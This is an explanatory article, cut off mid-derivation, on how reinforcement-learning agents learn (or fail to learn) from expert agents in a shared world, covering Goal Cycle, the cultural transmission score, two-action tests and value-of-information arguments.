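# When reinforcement-learning agents learn from experts around them

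## What does it mean to learn from an expert in the same world?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought reward. Most of this work puts one agent alone in its world, but people and many other animals also learn from those around them. Fish, for example, find safe food in unfamiliar water by noticing where other fish gather. Biologists call this social learning. *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)* (Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard definition: an animal learns socially when it picks up a behaviour by watching or interacting with another member of its species, or with something that the other has produced. In work on artificial agents, the agent in training is the novice, and it learns from an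 expert, which is any agent in the same world that already does the task well, whether a trained agent, a scripted bot or a person.

A novice can watch an expert succeed repeatedly and learn nothing from it. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learned from reward alone. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) found a similar result in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*. They built a multi-player version of Craftax, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements, and trained novices alongside agents that were already skilled. Novices that could see the experts averaged 14.44 achievements per episode, and novices that could not see them averaged 15.44. With a spread of about 1.3 either way, that is no real difference. The test was imperfect, because the experts averaged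 only 15.84 themselves, which left novices little to learn from them, and the agents tended to drift out of each other's sight. Novices had far more to learn in the 2021 experiments, but those trained on reward alone still did no better with experts present than novices training alone.

### Agents, rewards and memory

Ndousse and colleagues use a small imaginary world to explain the difficulty. A room has some keys and a locked door, with a goal on the other side. An agent must pick up a key, open the door and walk to the goal, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. The keys never run out and the door closes behind each agent that goes through, so one agent's success does not make the task easier for the next.

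At each step the agent receives an observation, perhaps a small image of its surroundings, and chooses an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. One run from start to finish is an episode, after which the world resets. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer the shorter route. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

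In current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights (about 670,000 in the 2021 experiments, which is small). Training runs many episodes, computes a loss (a number that falls as the network does better), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Model-free reinforcement learning does this without learning to predict how the world changes. It needs rewards, but in the key room the reward is zero at almost every step, and an agent that wanders at random may never reach the goal.

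Often the agent also sees only part of the state that determines its reward, which is called partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory by carrying a summary of past observations from one step to the next. A novice also needs this memory to work out what an expert just did, because one still image of the expert beside a door doesn't show it. The novice has to compare at least two moments.

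Even an agent with memory may not walk over to keep an expert in view, because the only purpose of doing so is to gather information. Murphy notes that recurrent policies typically do not plan such actions, although training across many related tasks can produce this behaviour.

### An expert with no reason to teach

The key room could also contain an expert, a second agent that already knows what keys are for. In the setting that Ndousse and colleagues study, the two agents share no weights, and each earns only its own reward, so the novice gets nothing when the expert reaches the goal, and the expert gets nothing for being watched. The novice has no access to the expert's observations or actions. It sees the expert only as part of the environment, with nothing to mark which pixels are another agent, and the expert can move out of view.

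*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that learns alone with one that can see an expert. It splits what the novice observes into two parts: c, which the novice's actions can influence, and e, which shows the expert. An agent alone chooses its action a based on c, using a policy π(a | c). With an expert in view, the policy becomes π(a | c, e). This larger set of policies includes every policy that ignores e, so its best policy is at least as good as the best solitary one. The argument assumes that the expert doesn't change the novice's rewards or the effects of its actions. It also assumes that the expert's own policy stays fixed, because otherwise the rules of the novice's world would keep shifting. Even under these assumptions, the argument shows only that good policies exist, and training may never find them.

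*Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), a blog post from the project that led to the 2021 paper, explains why a designer might leave out any encouragement to copy, even though it would be easy to add. If agents receive a reward for some social behaviour and then show it, the experiment establishes that the reward was sufficient. If independent agents show the behaviour without encouragement, it looks more like a property of the situation, and we should expect other capable agents to show it in similar situations. The second conclusion is more valuable, for example to somebody who wants to know whether automated traders will learn tricks from one another. It is also harder to establish, because what counts as "without encouragement" depends on everything the designer fixed beforehand.

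### What other methods hand to the learner

The established ways of learning from an expert supply much more information. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, starts from a recorded list of pairs: what the expert observed, sᵢ, and what it then did, aᵢ. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the expert's choices probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

For the key room, this means a log of everything the expert saw and did. The learner needs no reward, but *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that it has no experience of what happens after a wrong move. A small mistake takes it to a place the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another, and the errors compound. Murphy describes a well-known fix called DAgger, which lets the learner act, has the expert give the right action for each state the learner reached, and adds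 these answers to the data. This helps, but it requires an expert who is available to answer.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on that function. From enough runs through the key room, it might assign a high reward to the far side of the door. Borsa and colleagues list several drawbacks. Like cloning, the method almost always needs the expert's trajectories in the learner's own terms, or an explicit translation between the two. It also needs assumptions about the shape of the reward, and small errors in the inferred reward can grow once an agent plans with it. A novice in a shared world can skip the inference because it already receives the true reward whenever it reaches the goal.

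In training from human feedback, people judge the agent's behaviour instead of demonstrating the task. They compare or rate pieces of that behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. The agent learns whether its own attempt at the door looked promising, without needing to see anyone open it. The people are also there to teach, which Ndousse and colleagues give as one difference from their own setting.

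A novice in a shared world receives less than any of these: only its own reward and pixels that happen to include an expert. But it can ignore an expert who is not worth following, whereas a cloned policy reproduces whatever was in the recordings. The timing also differs, because imitation learning transfers skill during training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) aims for a network that picks up a new behaviour from a demonstrator within a single episode, after its weights have stopped changing.

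### Following, imitating, emulating, and learning about doors

An expert's presence can change a novice's behaviour in several different ways, which researchers who study animal behaviour have spent decades separating.

The novice may just follow the expert wherever it goes. This is enough in a world where reaching the goal only takes walking, but in the key room it leaves the novice at a closed door without a key.

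Imitation means copying the behaviour itself, which here is going to the key, picking it up, carrying it to the door and opening the door. Biologists often reserve the word for new or otherwise improbable acts, so walking in the same direction as somebody else does not count. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* uses "emulation" to mean copying the result or the intention without the means. A novice who emulates sees the expert on the far side of the door and tries to get there too, perhaps with a nearer key and by another route.

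The novice may instead learn a fact about the world, that keys open doors. Borsa and colleagues take this distinction from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who divides learning by watching others into imitation, which is learning about behaviour, and non-imitative social learning, which is learning about the environment. Knowledge about the environment stays useful when the novice has a different goal from the expert. Non-imitative social learning is easy to confuse with a weaker effect called local enhancement, in which the expert's activity draws the novice towards the keys and the novice then learns what they do by ordinary trial and error.

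All of these can produce the same score while the expert is present, but their results differ when something changes. If the expert is removed, a follower has nothing to guide it. If the keys are moved, an agent that literally copies the expert's movements fails, while an emulator still succeeds. If a second door is added that the expert never touched, the novice that learned what keys do has the advantage.

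Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, compared two of these mechanisms in simulation, on a 10-by-10 grid with walls and four possible reward sites. One rule, which amounts to following, mixed the learner's own policy with a tendency to step towards the expert. The other, modelled on local enhancement, added a bonus to the learner's estimate of an action's value whenever the expert took that action in that place. Neither rule involved inferring what the expert wanted. With the expert present, both kinds of learner beat the best solitary learner. Once the expert left, model-free followers fell below model-free agents that had always been alone, but followers that had also been building an internal map of the grid kept improving and ended up ahead of the learners that had received the bonus.

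But these rules are built in. The learner is told to move towards the expert, or reads the expert's position and action directly. A novice in the shared-world setting would have to discover for itself that the moving shape is worth paying attention to.

### The Goal Cycle task

Much of the later evidence comes from a task called Goal Cycle, which Ndousse and colleagues designed to make watching others worthwhile. The world is a 13-by-13 grid with a few obstacles and, in the basic version, three goal tiles. The goal tiles look alike, and they and the obstacles move to random positions at the start of every episode. The agent's task is to visit the goals repeatedly in the correct order, which isn't shown on the screen. An agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid.

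The scoring is as follows:

- The first goal an agent reaches in an episode always gives +1.
- Each later goal gives +1 if it is the next one in the correct order.
- A goal out of order costs 1.5 points in the standard version. Experimenters can change this exploration penalty.

The agent can enter the cycle at any goal, so orders that differ only in their starting point count as one. This leaves n!/n = (n−1)! distinct orders for n goals. Three goals A, B and C have two orders: A→B→C→A and A→C→B→A. Four goals have six, because the three goals after A can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 ways.

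Because of the penalty, guessing loses points on average. With three goals, a blind choice of the second goal is right half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25. With four goals, it is right one time in three, and the average drops to about −0.67. An agent that remembers the answer can soon recover the loss by repeating the cycle, but one that doesn't is better off taking its first point and stopping.

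An expert in this task starts each episode without knowing the correct order of the goals. It finds the order by trial and error, incurring penalties for its mistakes, and then circles the goals collecting points. A novice can avoid some of those penalties by watching the expert. To make success visible to other agents, the designers made an agent's colour shift towards blue as it collects rewards and back towards red after a penalty. According to the 2020 blog post, novices in an earlier, more cluttered maze were seldom near enough to an expert to learn from it, whereas in Goal Cycle they quickly learn to head for a first goal, where experts pass by. The 2022 work on cultural transmission extended the task to three dimensions.

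### Auxiliary losses and rewards

Many of the attempts to make novices learn from experts add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that shapes the network's internal representation and leaves the agent's reward alone. The early layers of the network turn an observation into an internal summary, and the policy reads that summary. An auxiliary loss attaches a second set of output layers to the same summary and gives them another job, such as predicting some feature of the surroundings. Their errors flow back into the shared layers. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the combined objective as the main loss plus a weighted sum of the others:

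L = L_main + Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ

The weights λᵢ set how much each extra task counts. These tasks are useful because they give the shared layers a signal even on steps where the reward is zero. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2016 experiment in which agents that had to predict depth performed significantly better than agents that received a depth map as an extra input. The benefit apparently came from having to work out the depth.

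A reward enters the return, so it can change which policy is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to tap it endlessly instead of trying to win. Some carefully constructed bonuses provably avoid this. An auxiliary loss adds nothing to the return, so an agent that predicted its surroundings perfectly but never reached a goal would still score zero. In practice, though, both objectives update the same weights, so a badly chosen λ can hurt the main task. The 2025 survey also notes that no theory guarantees an auxiliary task will help.

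Ye and colleagues tried both kinds of addition in their survival game. A bonus for staying within sight of other players kept the agents together, but they completed fewer achievements as a result. An auxiliary loss for predicting the other players hardly changed the novices' scores. The team's explanation is that this loss applies only to agents in the field of view and gave the novices no reason to keep anyone there.

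## How can we tell that an agent has learned from the expert?

Suppose a novice in Goal Cycle visits the goals in the right order and collects nearly as many points as the expert beside it. It may have learned the order by watching the expert, but it could also have got the same score in several other ways.

The agent may have memorised a route. If training reuses only a few layouts, the network's weights can store the route through each one, and the agent no longer needs to watch the expert. The expert may well have helped it find those routes during training, but the agent would not know the way through a new layout.

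An agent that scores well may have solved the task alone. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the 2022 work on cultural transmission, describes an example in a small, empty world with four goals. The agent learned first to follow a scripted expert, then to remember the expert's route, and finally to work out the order of the goals by experiment. By then it was collecting points faster than the expert, which walked through the centre of every goal when touching the edge was enough. The agent's score was still rising after it had stopped using the expert.

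An agent may also do better near an expert because the expert has changed the world. In Ye and colleagues' survival game, players need a crafting table to make tools, and they can use tables that others have placed. When four agents learned together from scratch, with no expert, they used a table they had placed themselves less than 10% of the time. They reached some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace, more often than an agent training alone, and none of them needed to watch another player to do it. In the tests with experts, Ye and colleagues therefore kept the experts in the world in every condition and only made them invisible to the novice in the control condition, so the tables were there either way.

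Finally, another agent's presence may affect learning even when its behaviour does not. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of research on pigeons, notes that animals sometimes learn faster just because another animal is there. An artificial agent could similarly learn to explore more boldly whenever another agent is present, without using anything that agent does.

An agent can come to resemble an expert without learning from it. Keßler and colleagues compared their simulated learners' internal estimates of value with the expert's. Even the solitary learners' estimates came to resemble the expert's, because they had learned in the same environment. The evidence of transmission was that the social learners' estimates resembled the expert's more closely than the solitary learners' did, except in the model-free followers.

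### The cultural transmission score

Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted to measure few-shot imitation, their name for picking up a new behaviour from a demonstrator within one episode. They test one trained network under three conditions and combine the results:

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

- E is the expert's total score in an episode.
- A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present for the whole episode.
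- A_solo is the same agent's score without the expert.
- A_half is its score when the expert is present from the start and disappears halfway through.

The first term measures what the agent gains when the expert is there throughout, and the second measures what it gains when it does the second half alone. Subtracting A_solo removes what the agent could do without the expert. Dividing by E makes tasks with different maximum scores comparable, which is necessary because larger worlds have longer walks between goals, so everyone scores fewer points.

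The table gives some invented cases, all with an expert that scores 20.

| Agent | A_solo | A_full | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers perfectly | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Follows imperfectly, remembers well | 2 | 18 | 17 | 0.775 |
| Nearly as good as the expert when alone | 16 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |

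An agent that ignores the expert scores the same in all three conditions, so both terms are 0. A perfect follower with no memory matches the expert while the expert is present, so its first term is ½ × 20/20 = 0.5. In the half condition it earns 10 points and then stops, so its second term is ½ × 10/20 = 0.25, and the total is 0.75. An agent that also continues perfectly after the expert leaves gets 0.5 from each term.

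Unlike the perfect follower, the imperfect one loses some points while following but keeps going after the expert leaves. Its terms are ½ × (18 − 2)/20 = 0.4 and ½ × (17 − 2)/20 = 0.375, which add up to 0.775. That is only 0.025 more than the score of the agent with no memory, a difference that could easily disappear in the variation between training runs.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

CT = (½(A_full + A_half) − A_solo)/E

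The score depends on A_full and A_half only through their sum, so an agent that loses points by following the expert clumsily can make them up by remembering what the expert did. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the score "does not distinguish well" between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall.

The remedy is to measure directly what the agent earns after the expert has left. In the half condition, the perfect follower earns 10 points before the expert leaves and none afterwards. If the imperfect follower earns 9 before, half of its usual 18, it earns 8 afterwards. The 2022 and 2023 papers both include separate recall tests of this kind.

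A score well above 0.75 is still some evidence of memory, because an agent that only follows the expert can't normally score that high. It could if it outscored the expert while following, or if its solo score were negative. A score below 0.75 doesn't show that the agent lacks memory.

A low score can also mean that the agent had little to gain. The last agent in the table makes full use of the expert but scores 0.2, because it already earned 16 points alone. An agent that never beats the expert can't score above 1 − A_solo/E. The novices of Ye and colleagues did almost as well as the experts even without seeing them. Their limit was therefore only about 0.025, and their measured score was near zero, as expected.

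Ye and colleagues also used the formula, but to measure whether seeing an expert during training helped the novices. Their three A scores come from separately trained agents: one that never saw the expert in training, one that always did, and one that saw it for the first 50 steps of each episode. Bhoopchand and colleagues hold the network fixed and measure what it picks up from an expert within one episode, so an agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

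### The two-action test

An agent might get a high cultural transmission score merely because an expert is present, whatever the expert does. To rule this out, the team borrowed a design that Dawson and Foss introduced in a 1965 study of budgerigars. The experimenter sets a problem with two equally good solutions and shows some animals one solution and the rest the other. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, that particular demonstration must have influenced them.

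Research on animals shows why both demonstrations are necessary. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), bees could open a box of sugar solution by pushing either a red tab clockwise or a blue tab anticlockwise. Six colonies each had one trained demonstrator, which pushed the red tab in three colonies and the blue tab in the other three. On average, 98.6% of the openings by the other bees used the demonstrated method, although 12 of the 22 bees that learned to open the box tried the other method at least once.

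Some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also learned to open the box, mostly by pushing blue. In the control colony with the most openings, 94.1% were blue. If all the demonstrators had pushed blue, the bees would have seemed to strongly prefer the demonstrated method, when they mostly just preferred blue. The convincing evidence comes from the three colonies with red-pushing demonstrators, where at least 98.4% of openings were red.

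Suwandschieff and colleagues dealt with a similar bias in kea, a species of parrot, which had to remove a stopper from a box by pulling or pushing it. Four birds that had seen no demonstration pulled every time, so the team trained its demonstrators to push. The stoppers came in two colours. If a bird chose the demonstrated colour but pulled, that would suggest the demonstration had drawn its attention to the stopper but the bird had not copied the action.

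The three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle rewards the correct order in either direction, so if A→B→C→D→A is correct, A→D→C→B→A is too. With n goals, a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four goals and one in twelve for five. The expert demonstrates only one of the two directions, chosen at random each time. An agent that always preferred one direction, or that treated the expert's presence as a signal to start exploring, would match the expert's direction about half the time.

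In a 2022 paper by Bhoopchand and colleagues, the trained agent matched the demonstrated direction in every correct cycle it completed over 1,000 trials, both while the expert was present and after the expert had left. This is very strong evidence that information passed from the expert to the agent within the episode. Plots of single episodes also support this conclusion. The agent failed to solve the task without the expert, and when the expert demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that order. Neither solo problem-solving nor a memorised solution would explain its repeating the wrong order.

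The 100% figure counts only correct, complete cycles, so it doesn't show how often the agent completed one. An agent that finished few cycles, always in the demonstrated direction, would also score 100%.

The test also doesn't show exactly what the agent copied. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* criticises an earlier two-action experiment for the same reason. In that experiment, one chimpanzee used a stick to lift a block out of the way of some food, and another used the same stick to push the block. Each action had its own visible result, so an observer that copied only the result would have seemed to copy the action. The same problem arises here, because changing direction round the goals changes both the agent's movements and the order in which it reaches the goals. Bhoopchand and colleagues define imitation as copying body movement, which this test can't establish,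 because an agent that noted which goal came next and found its own way there would also pass.

### Held-out tasks and recorded human players

To rule out memorised routes, the researchers tested their agents on held-out tasks, which they never used to update the network's weights. They picked these tasks by hand to cover a range of worlds and goal orders, without regard to how well agents did on them.

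The same random generator produced the training tasks and the held-out ones, so the two sets could overlap. The 2022 paper estimates how likely this is for five goals in a flat, empty world 32 metres across. Dividing the world into 25 large squares gives 53,130 ways to place the goals. Each goal also has a different colour from a set of eight, which brings the total to about 3 million combinations. Training used at most 50 of these and testing used 12. If every combination is equally likely, the chance that any test layout also appeared in training is about 1 in 5,000, and obstacles and hills make it smaller.

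Ndousse and colleagues made a bigger change between training and testing. They trained agents with three goals, then tested them without further training in a four-goal version and in two larger worlds with walls, each with new experts. An agent could pass either kind of test by working out the new task by itself, so both still need a comparison with the agent alone.

Bhoopchand and colleagues changed the expert as well. The experts in training were scripted bots, so an agent might have learned to follow only experts that moved like the bots. For the held-out tasks, a team member who knew the correct order played each one alone, and the researchers replayed the recording as the expert. The human player took a few seconds to get oriented and didn't follow exactly the same path on each lap. In the 2022 paper, the best agent reached a cultural transmission score of 0.85 on the four-goal tasks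 in empty worlds, with lower scores for five goals. Perfect following alone would normally give a score below 0.85, and the agent had never encountered a human-controlled expert in training.

But all the recordings came from one person, so the team says it can't make statistically significant claims about people in general. A recording also keeps playing when the agent falls behind. The task only involves walking from goal to goal, which leaves a person few sensible ways to behave, so success here is weak evidence that agents could learn from demonstrations of, say, cooking or building.

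The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know what their agent remembered. It may have stored a path through space, such as "left past the hill, then straight on", or the order of the goals, such as "red, then green, then blue". Both produce the same behaviour as long as the goals don't move. To find out which it was, they suggest moving the goals when the expert disappears but keeping their order the same. An agent that had remembered a path would walk to where the goals used to be, while one that had remembered the order would go to their new positions.

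## When is the task's own reward enough?

A novice can learn to use an expert from the task's reward alone when the expert's behaviour reveals something the novice can't see for itself. The main evidence comes from experiments that Borsa and colleagues described in 2017 and expanded on in a 2019 publication. Their novice received a reward only for reaching a goal, not for watching, following or copying anyone. In several tasks, it still learned to find the expert and follow it.

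### Rooms with a hidden goal

The simplest world was a grid divided into two rooms, with a possible goal in each of the eight corners. In each episode, one corner was chosen at random as the goal, and the novice had to reach it in as few steps as possible. A scripted expert always walked straight to the goal, then reappeared at a random position and did so again, so the novice could see several demonstrations in one episode. The expert did not respond to the novice or affect its movements or rewards.

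The novice saw the whole map from above as a stack of layers, with one for the walls and another for its own position. The team compared four conditions by adding a layer for the expert, a layer for the goal, both, or neither. They trained the novices with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of the expected return from each state, and tried networks with and without memory.

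When the goal was on the map, the expert made no difference to how long novices took to learn or how fast they ended up, even though novices with an expert had an extra layer of the map to learn to ignore. When the goal was hidden, the two groups did about equally well early in training, but the novices with an expert later did clearly better. They can't have memorised a route, because the goal moved between episodes, and the expert did nothing to make the world easier.

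The team then added a third room and a fourth, and continued training the same novices in each larger layout. With four rooms and a hidden goal, solitary novices and novices that started from scratch in that layout did not always reach the goal. A novice that had already learned to use the expert in the smaller layouts could do the task almost immediately.

In a second series, the novice saw only a window about the size of one room, centred on itself. This makes learning from others much harder, because a novice that doesn't keep up with the expert loses sight of it. Training began in a single room, where the expert didn't help. With two rooms and a hidden goal, novices with an expert did better than novices without one. With three and four rooms, novices with an expert matched or slightly beat solitary novices that had the goal layer. The goal layer was less useful here because it showed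 the goal only once the goal was inside the window, whereas an expert heading for a distant corner showed the direction earlier.

Videos show that the trained novices had learned to look for the expert, get as close to it as they could and follow it to the goal. A trained novice also followed the expert to goals in a nine-room maze that it had never seen, with no further training. Following the expert doesn't require any knowledge of the maze, so this result isn't very surprising. Without the expert, the same novice waited in its starting room.

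The novices also didn't copy the expert move by move. In one test, Borsa and colleagues gave the novice four diagonal moves that the expert didn't have, and the novice used them more than half the time.

### What it is worth to see the expert

As the first section explained, a novice that can see the expert can always ignore it, so seeing the expert can't lower the best achievable return. Decision theory has a measure of how much an observation can raise it, the value of information:

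VoI = (best expected return with the observation) − (best expected return without it)

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give an example that amounts to guessing a coin flip. The agent earns 1 if its choice matches a random bit and 0 otherwise. If it sees the bit first, it always earns 1. If it doesn't, it can't average more than 0.5, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5.

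There is also a general test for worthless observations. An observation has no value if it adds no information about the rewards that the agent's action can affect, once that action and everything else the agent observes are known. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that no better test is possible from the structure of a problem alone when there is a single decision, and van Merwijk and colleagues extended the result to many problems with several decisions. An observation that the test doesn't rule out can still be worthless in a particular case, because information has value only if it changes what the agent should do.

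When the map shows the goal, the novice learns nothing new from the expert's movements, but they can shorten the search considerably if the goal is hidden. A novice that checks eight corners one by one needs 4.5 visits on average, because the goal is equally likely to be in any of them. If the expert's movements reveal only which room to search, four corners remain and the average falls to 2.5, while a novice that learns the exact corner needs only one visit.

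The potential saving also grows with the number of rooms. If each room has four possible goals, a novice that learns the exact corner saves an average of 1.5 visits in one room, 3.5 in two rooms and 7.5 in four. These figures ignore the distances between corners and any time the novice spends catching up with the expert. Borsa and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that the novice starts to attend to the expert once the potential gain over blind search is large enough.

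They also make the argument formally, for a family of tasks that differ only in where the reward is. A novice that can't tell which task it is in has to choose a policy that does well on average across all of them. Now suppose that some function φ of the expert's recent movements e identifies the task. The novice can then use the best policy for that particular task:

π(a | c, e) = π*_φ(e)(a | c)

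where c is the part of the world that the novice can influence, as before. Following the expert gets much of the same benefit without working out φ at all, because the expert leads the novice to the right corner anyway.

In these navigation tasks the expert has privileged information. When Ndousse and colleagues compare the work with their own, they emphasise that novices in the partially observed exploration tasks gained from experts only when the experts used information hidden from the novices.

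But an expert doesn't need privileged information to be worth watching. The 2019 version of the paper includes a task with two fruits that look alike, one worth +1 and the other −0.1. The other agent couldn't tell them apart either, so it picked one at random, and then briefly changed colour to show whether it had chosen well. A novice with memory learned to wait, watch the result and go directly to the good fruit. On its own, it would have picked the bad fruit half the time, at an average cost of 0.05 points and some extra walking. The other agent was hardly an expert, but its mistakes were as informative as its successes. (In a related task where the two agents' rewards were opposed, the novice learned to take the fruit that the other agent did not go for.)

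Privileged information can also cause trouble. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) warns that learning from a perfect oracle can be "disastrous" under partial observability, because the oracle may act on things the learner can't perceive. In the rooms, a novice that memorised the expert's route from one episode would usually walk to the wrong corner in the next. A follower avoids this problem as long as it can see the expert.

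### When the expert cannot matter

Bhoopchand and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can't produce cultural transmission when the task is fully observed and tabular and the expert doesn't affect the rewards. In a tabular task, the agent stores a separate number, Q, for each combination of state and action. Q is the return to expect if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards.

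The team makes the argument in words, but it is easy to write out using Borsa and colleagues' division of the state into c and e. If the expert influences neither the rewards nor the changes in c, the correct values satisfy

Q(c, e, a) = R(c, a) + γ Σ_c′ Σ_e′ P(c′ | c, a) P(e′ | e) max_a′ Q(c′, e′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, and c′ and e′ describe the next state. We can find the correct values by setting every Q to zero and applying the equation repeatedly. At the start, no value depends on e, so the last term is the same for every e′. Since the probabilities P(e′ | e) add up to 1, e drops out of the equation. The updated values don't depend on e either, and the same is true after every further update. Under the correct values, the novice therefore has no reason to respond to anything the expert does.

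**Full observation.** The state has to include everything that determines the reward. This is true in the rooms when the goal is on the map. If the goal is hidden, c no longer contains enough information to predict the reward, and the expert's movements become evidence about what is missing. Most realistic tasks don't meet this condition. A household robot can't see inside a closed cupboard, and an agent in Goal Cycle may see the goal tiles but never their correct order. The expert's knowledge of something hidden is useful only if that thing affects the novice's rewards.

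The derivation also requires that the novice's rewards not depend on the expert, so the expert can't affect the parts of the world that the novice uses. Ye and colleagues' survival game breaks this condition because players can use each other's crafting tables. Even a novice that saw the entire map could benefit from predicting where an expert was about to place a table. Competition for food would also give it a reason to keep track of others. But in these cases the novice could predict the expert's behavior and adapt to it, as it would with the weather, without learning any of the expert's skills.

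**A separate value for every state.** On a 10-by-10 grid without walls, a solitary agent can be in 100 positions. Adding the expert's position gives 10,000 combinations (if the two can share a square). An agent that stores its values in a table has to learn those for each combination separately, so including the expert only makes learning slower. A neural network doesn't fit this premise, because it uses the same weights for many states and usually can't represent every value exactly. For the network, "move towards the expert" might be easier to learn than a route through a complicated maze, even if the whole maze is on the map. Borsa and colleagues' novices were neural networks, but in those small layouts they gained nothing from the expert when the goal was on the map.

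The argument doesn't apply to the three-dimensional Goal Cycle task of Bhoopchand and colleagues, because that task is partially observed and requires a neural network. Their agent learned from experts in the task, but it was also trained with an attention loss and failed without it.

The argument also applies only to what an agent can learn from reward. Keßler and colleagues used tabular learners, but built in rules that gave them a reason to copy the expert when the task's reward did not. Learners with a bonus for the expert's actions reached the expert's level of performance within ten training episodes.

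### From a better policy to a learned one

The value of information compares the best policies with and without the expert, and training may not find either of them. The single room with a local view may be an example. The expert was rarely out of sight for long, and watching it should have saved the novices some visits to empty corners when the goal was hidden, but they showed no benefit.

To learn to follow an expert, a novice first has to connect its own rewards with the expert's behaviour, which Borsa and colleagues call "a highly non-trivial association". In a small layout, it could make this connection by accident. A wandering novice will sometimes reach the goal, and it will tend to get there sooner when it happens to be near the expert. Training then reinforces the moves that kept it there. This would explain why novices with an expert did no better at first and improved only later.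 It would also explain why adding rooms in stages helped, since the novices could make the connection while accidental successes were common and use it once they became rare.

Such accidents are less likely when rewards are very rare, or when following badly is worse than not following at all. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that in hard-to-explore tasks, reinforcement learning tends to get stuck on policies that no small change will improve, even though much better ones exist.

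An expert can also speed up learning without changing what the novice is eventually able to do, and the value of information does not measure this benefit. In a physical simulation from the 2019 version of the room experiments, the novice was a four-legged body. It first trained in a small room where only the other agent could see the goal, which gave it a reason to stay close. It then moved to a two-room maze where both agents could see the goal. The novice still stayed near the expert, and it found the reward much sooner than a four-legged agent that had practised in the first room alone. By the end of training, the two performed equally well without the expert.

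Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, found a similar benefit with no auxiliary losses. In one set of experiments, they trained successive generations of agents from scratch. Each new agent could see a trained agent from the previous generation, but less and less often as training went on. One task was to learn a fixed sequence of digits, with +1 for each correct prediction and −1 for each wrong one. The second generation outperformed an agent that had trained alone for five times as long. The earlier agents had no privileged information, and an agent that had mastered the sequence would have gained nothing from watching them, so they must have helped by making the sequence easier to learn. The conditions were favourable, however, because the new agent received feedback on every prediction and could quickly learn whether the earlier agent was worth copying.

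In a second set of experiments, Cook and colleagues trained agents to learn from others within an episode, using an expert that could see the full state. On the digit task, agents that trained with very accurate experts did worse later, and the team thinks this was because they relied on the expert too much. Experts that acted too randomly didn't help either, because the agents never learned to use them. The best experts for a navigation task were more accurate, though still imperfect, probably because the agent also had to learn to find the expert and keep up with it.

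Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, argue that "very little is needed" as built-in bias for imitation to emerge from trial and error, if the environment is right. The room experiments support this, but the environment helped a lot, with few possible goals, an expert that repeated its demonstrations, and layouts that grew in stages. Ye and colleagues' game breaks all three premises of the impossibility argument, and their novices still gained nothing from seeing experts, although they had little left to gain. In Goal Cycle, novices have much more to gain from watching an expert, but those that Ndousse and colleagues trained on reward alone didn't learn to do it either.

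## Why do agents ignore experts, and what does a prediction loss change?

The novices that ignored the experts in Goal Cycle could see them, had a memory, and could have earned many more points by watching them. Ndousse and colleagues attribute this to how model-free training turns rewards into changes in the network. When they also trained the network to predict what it would see next, and made no other change, most novices learned from the experts.

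### Why watching teaches nothing

Suppose a novice wanders round the key room for a whole episode without reaching the goal. Halfway through, the expert picks up a key and opens the door in full view. The simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, changes the weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = Σₜ Rₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

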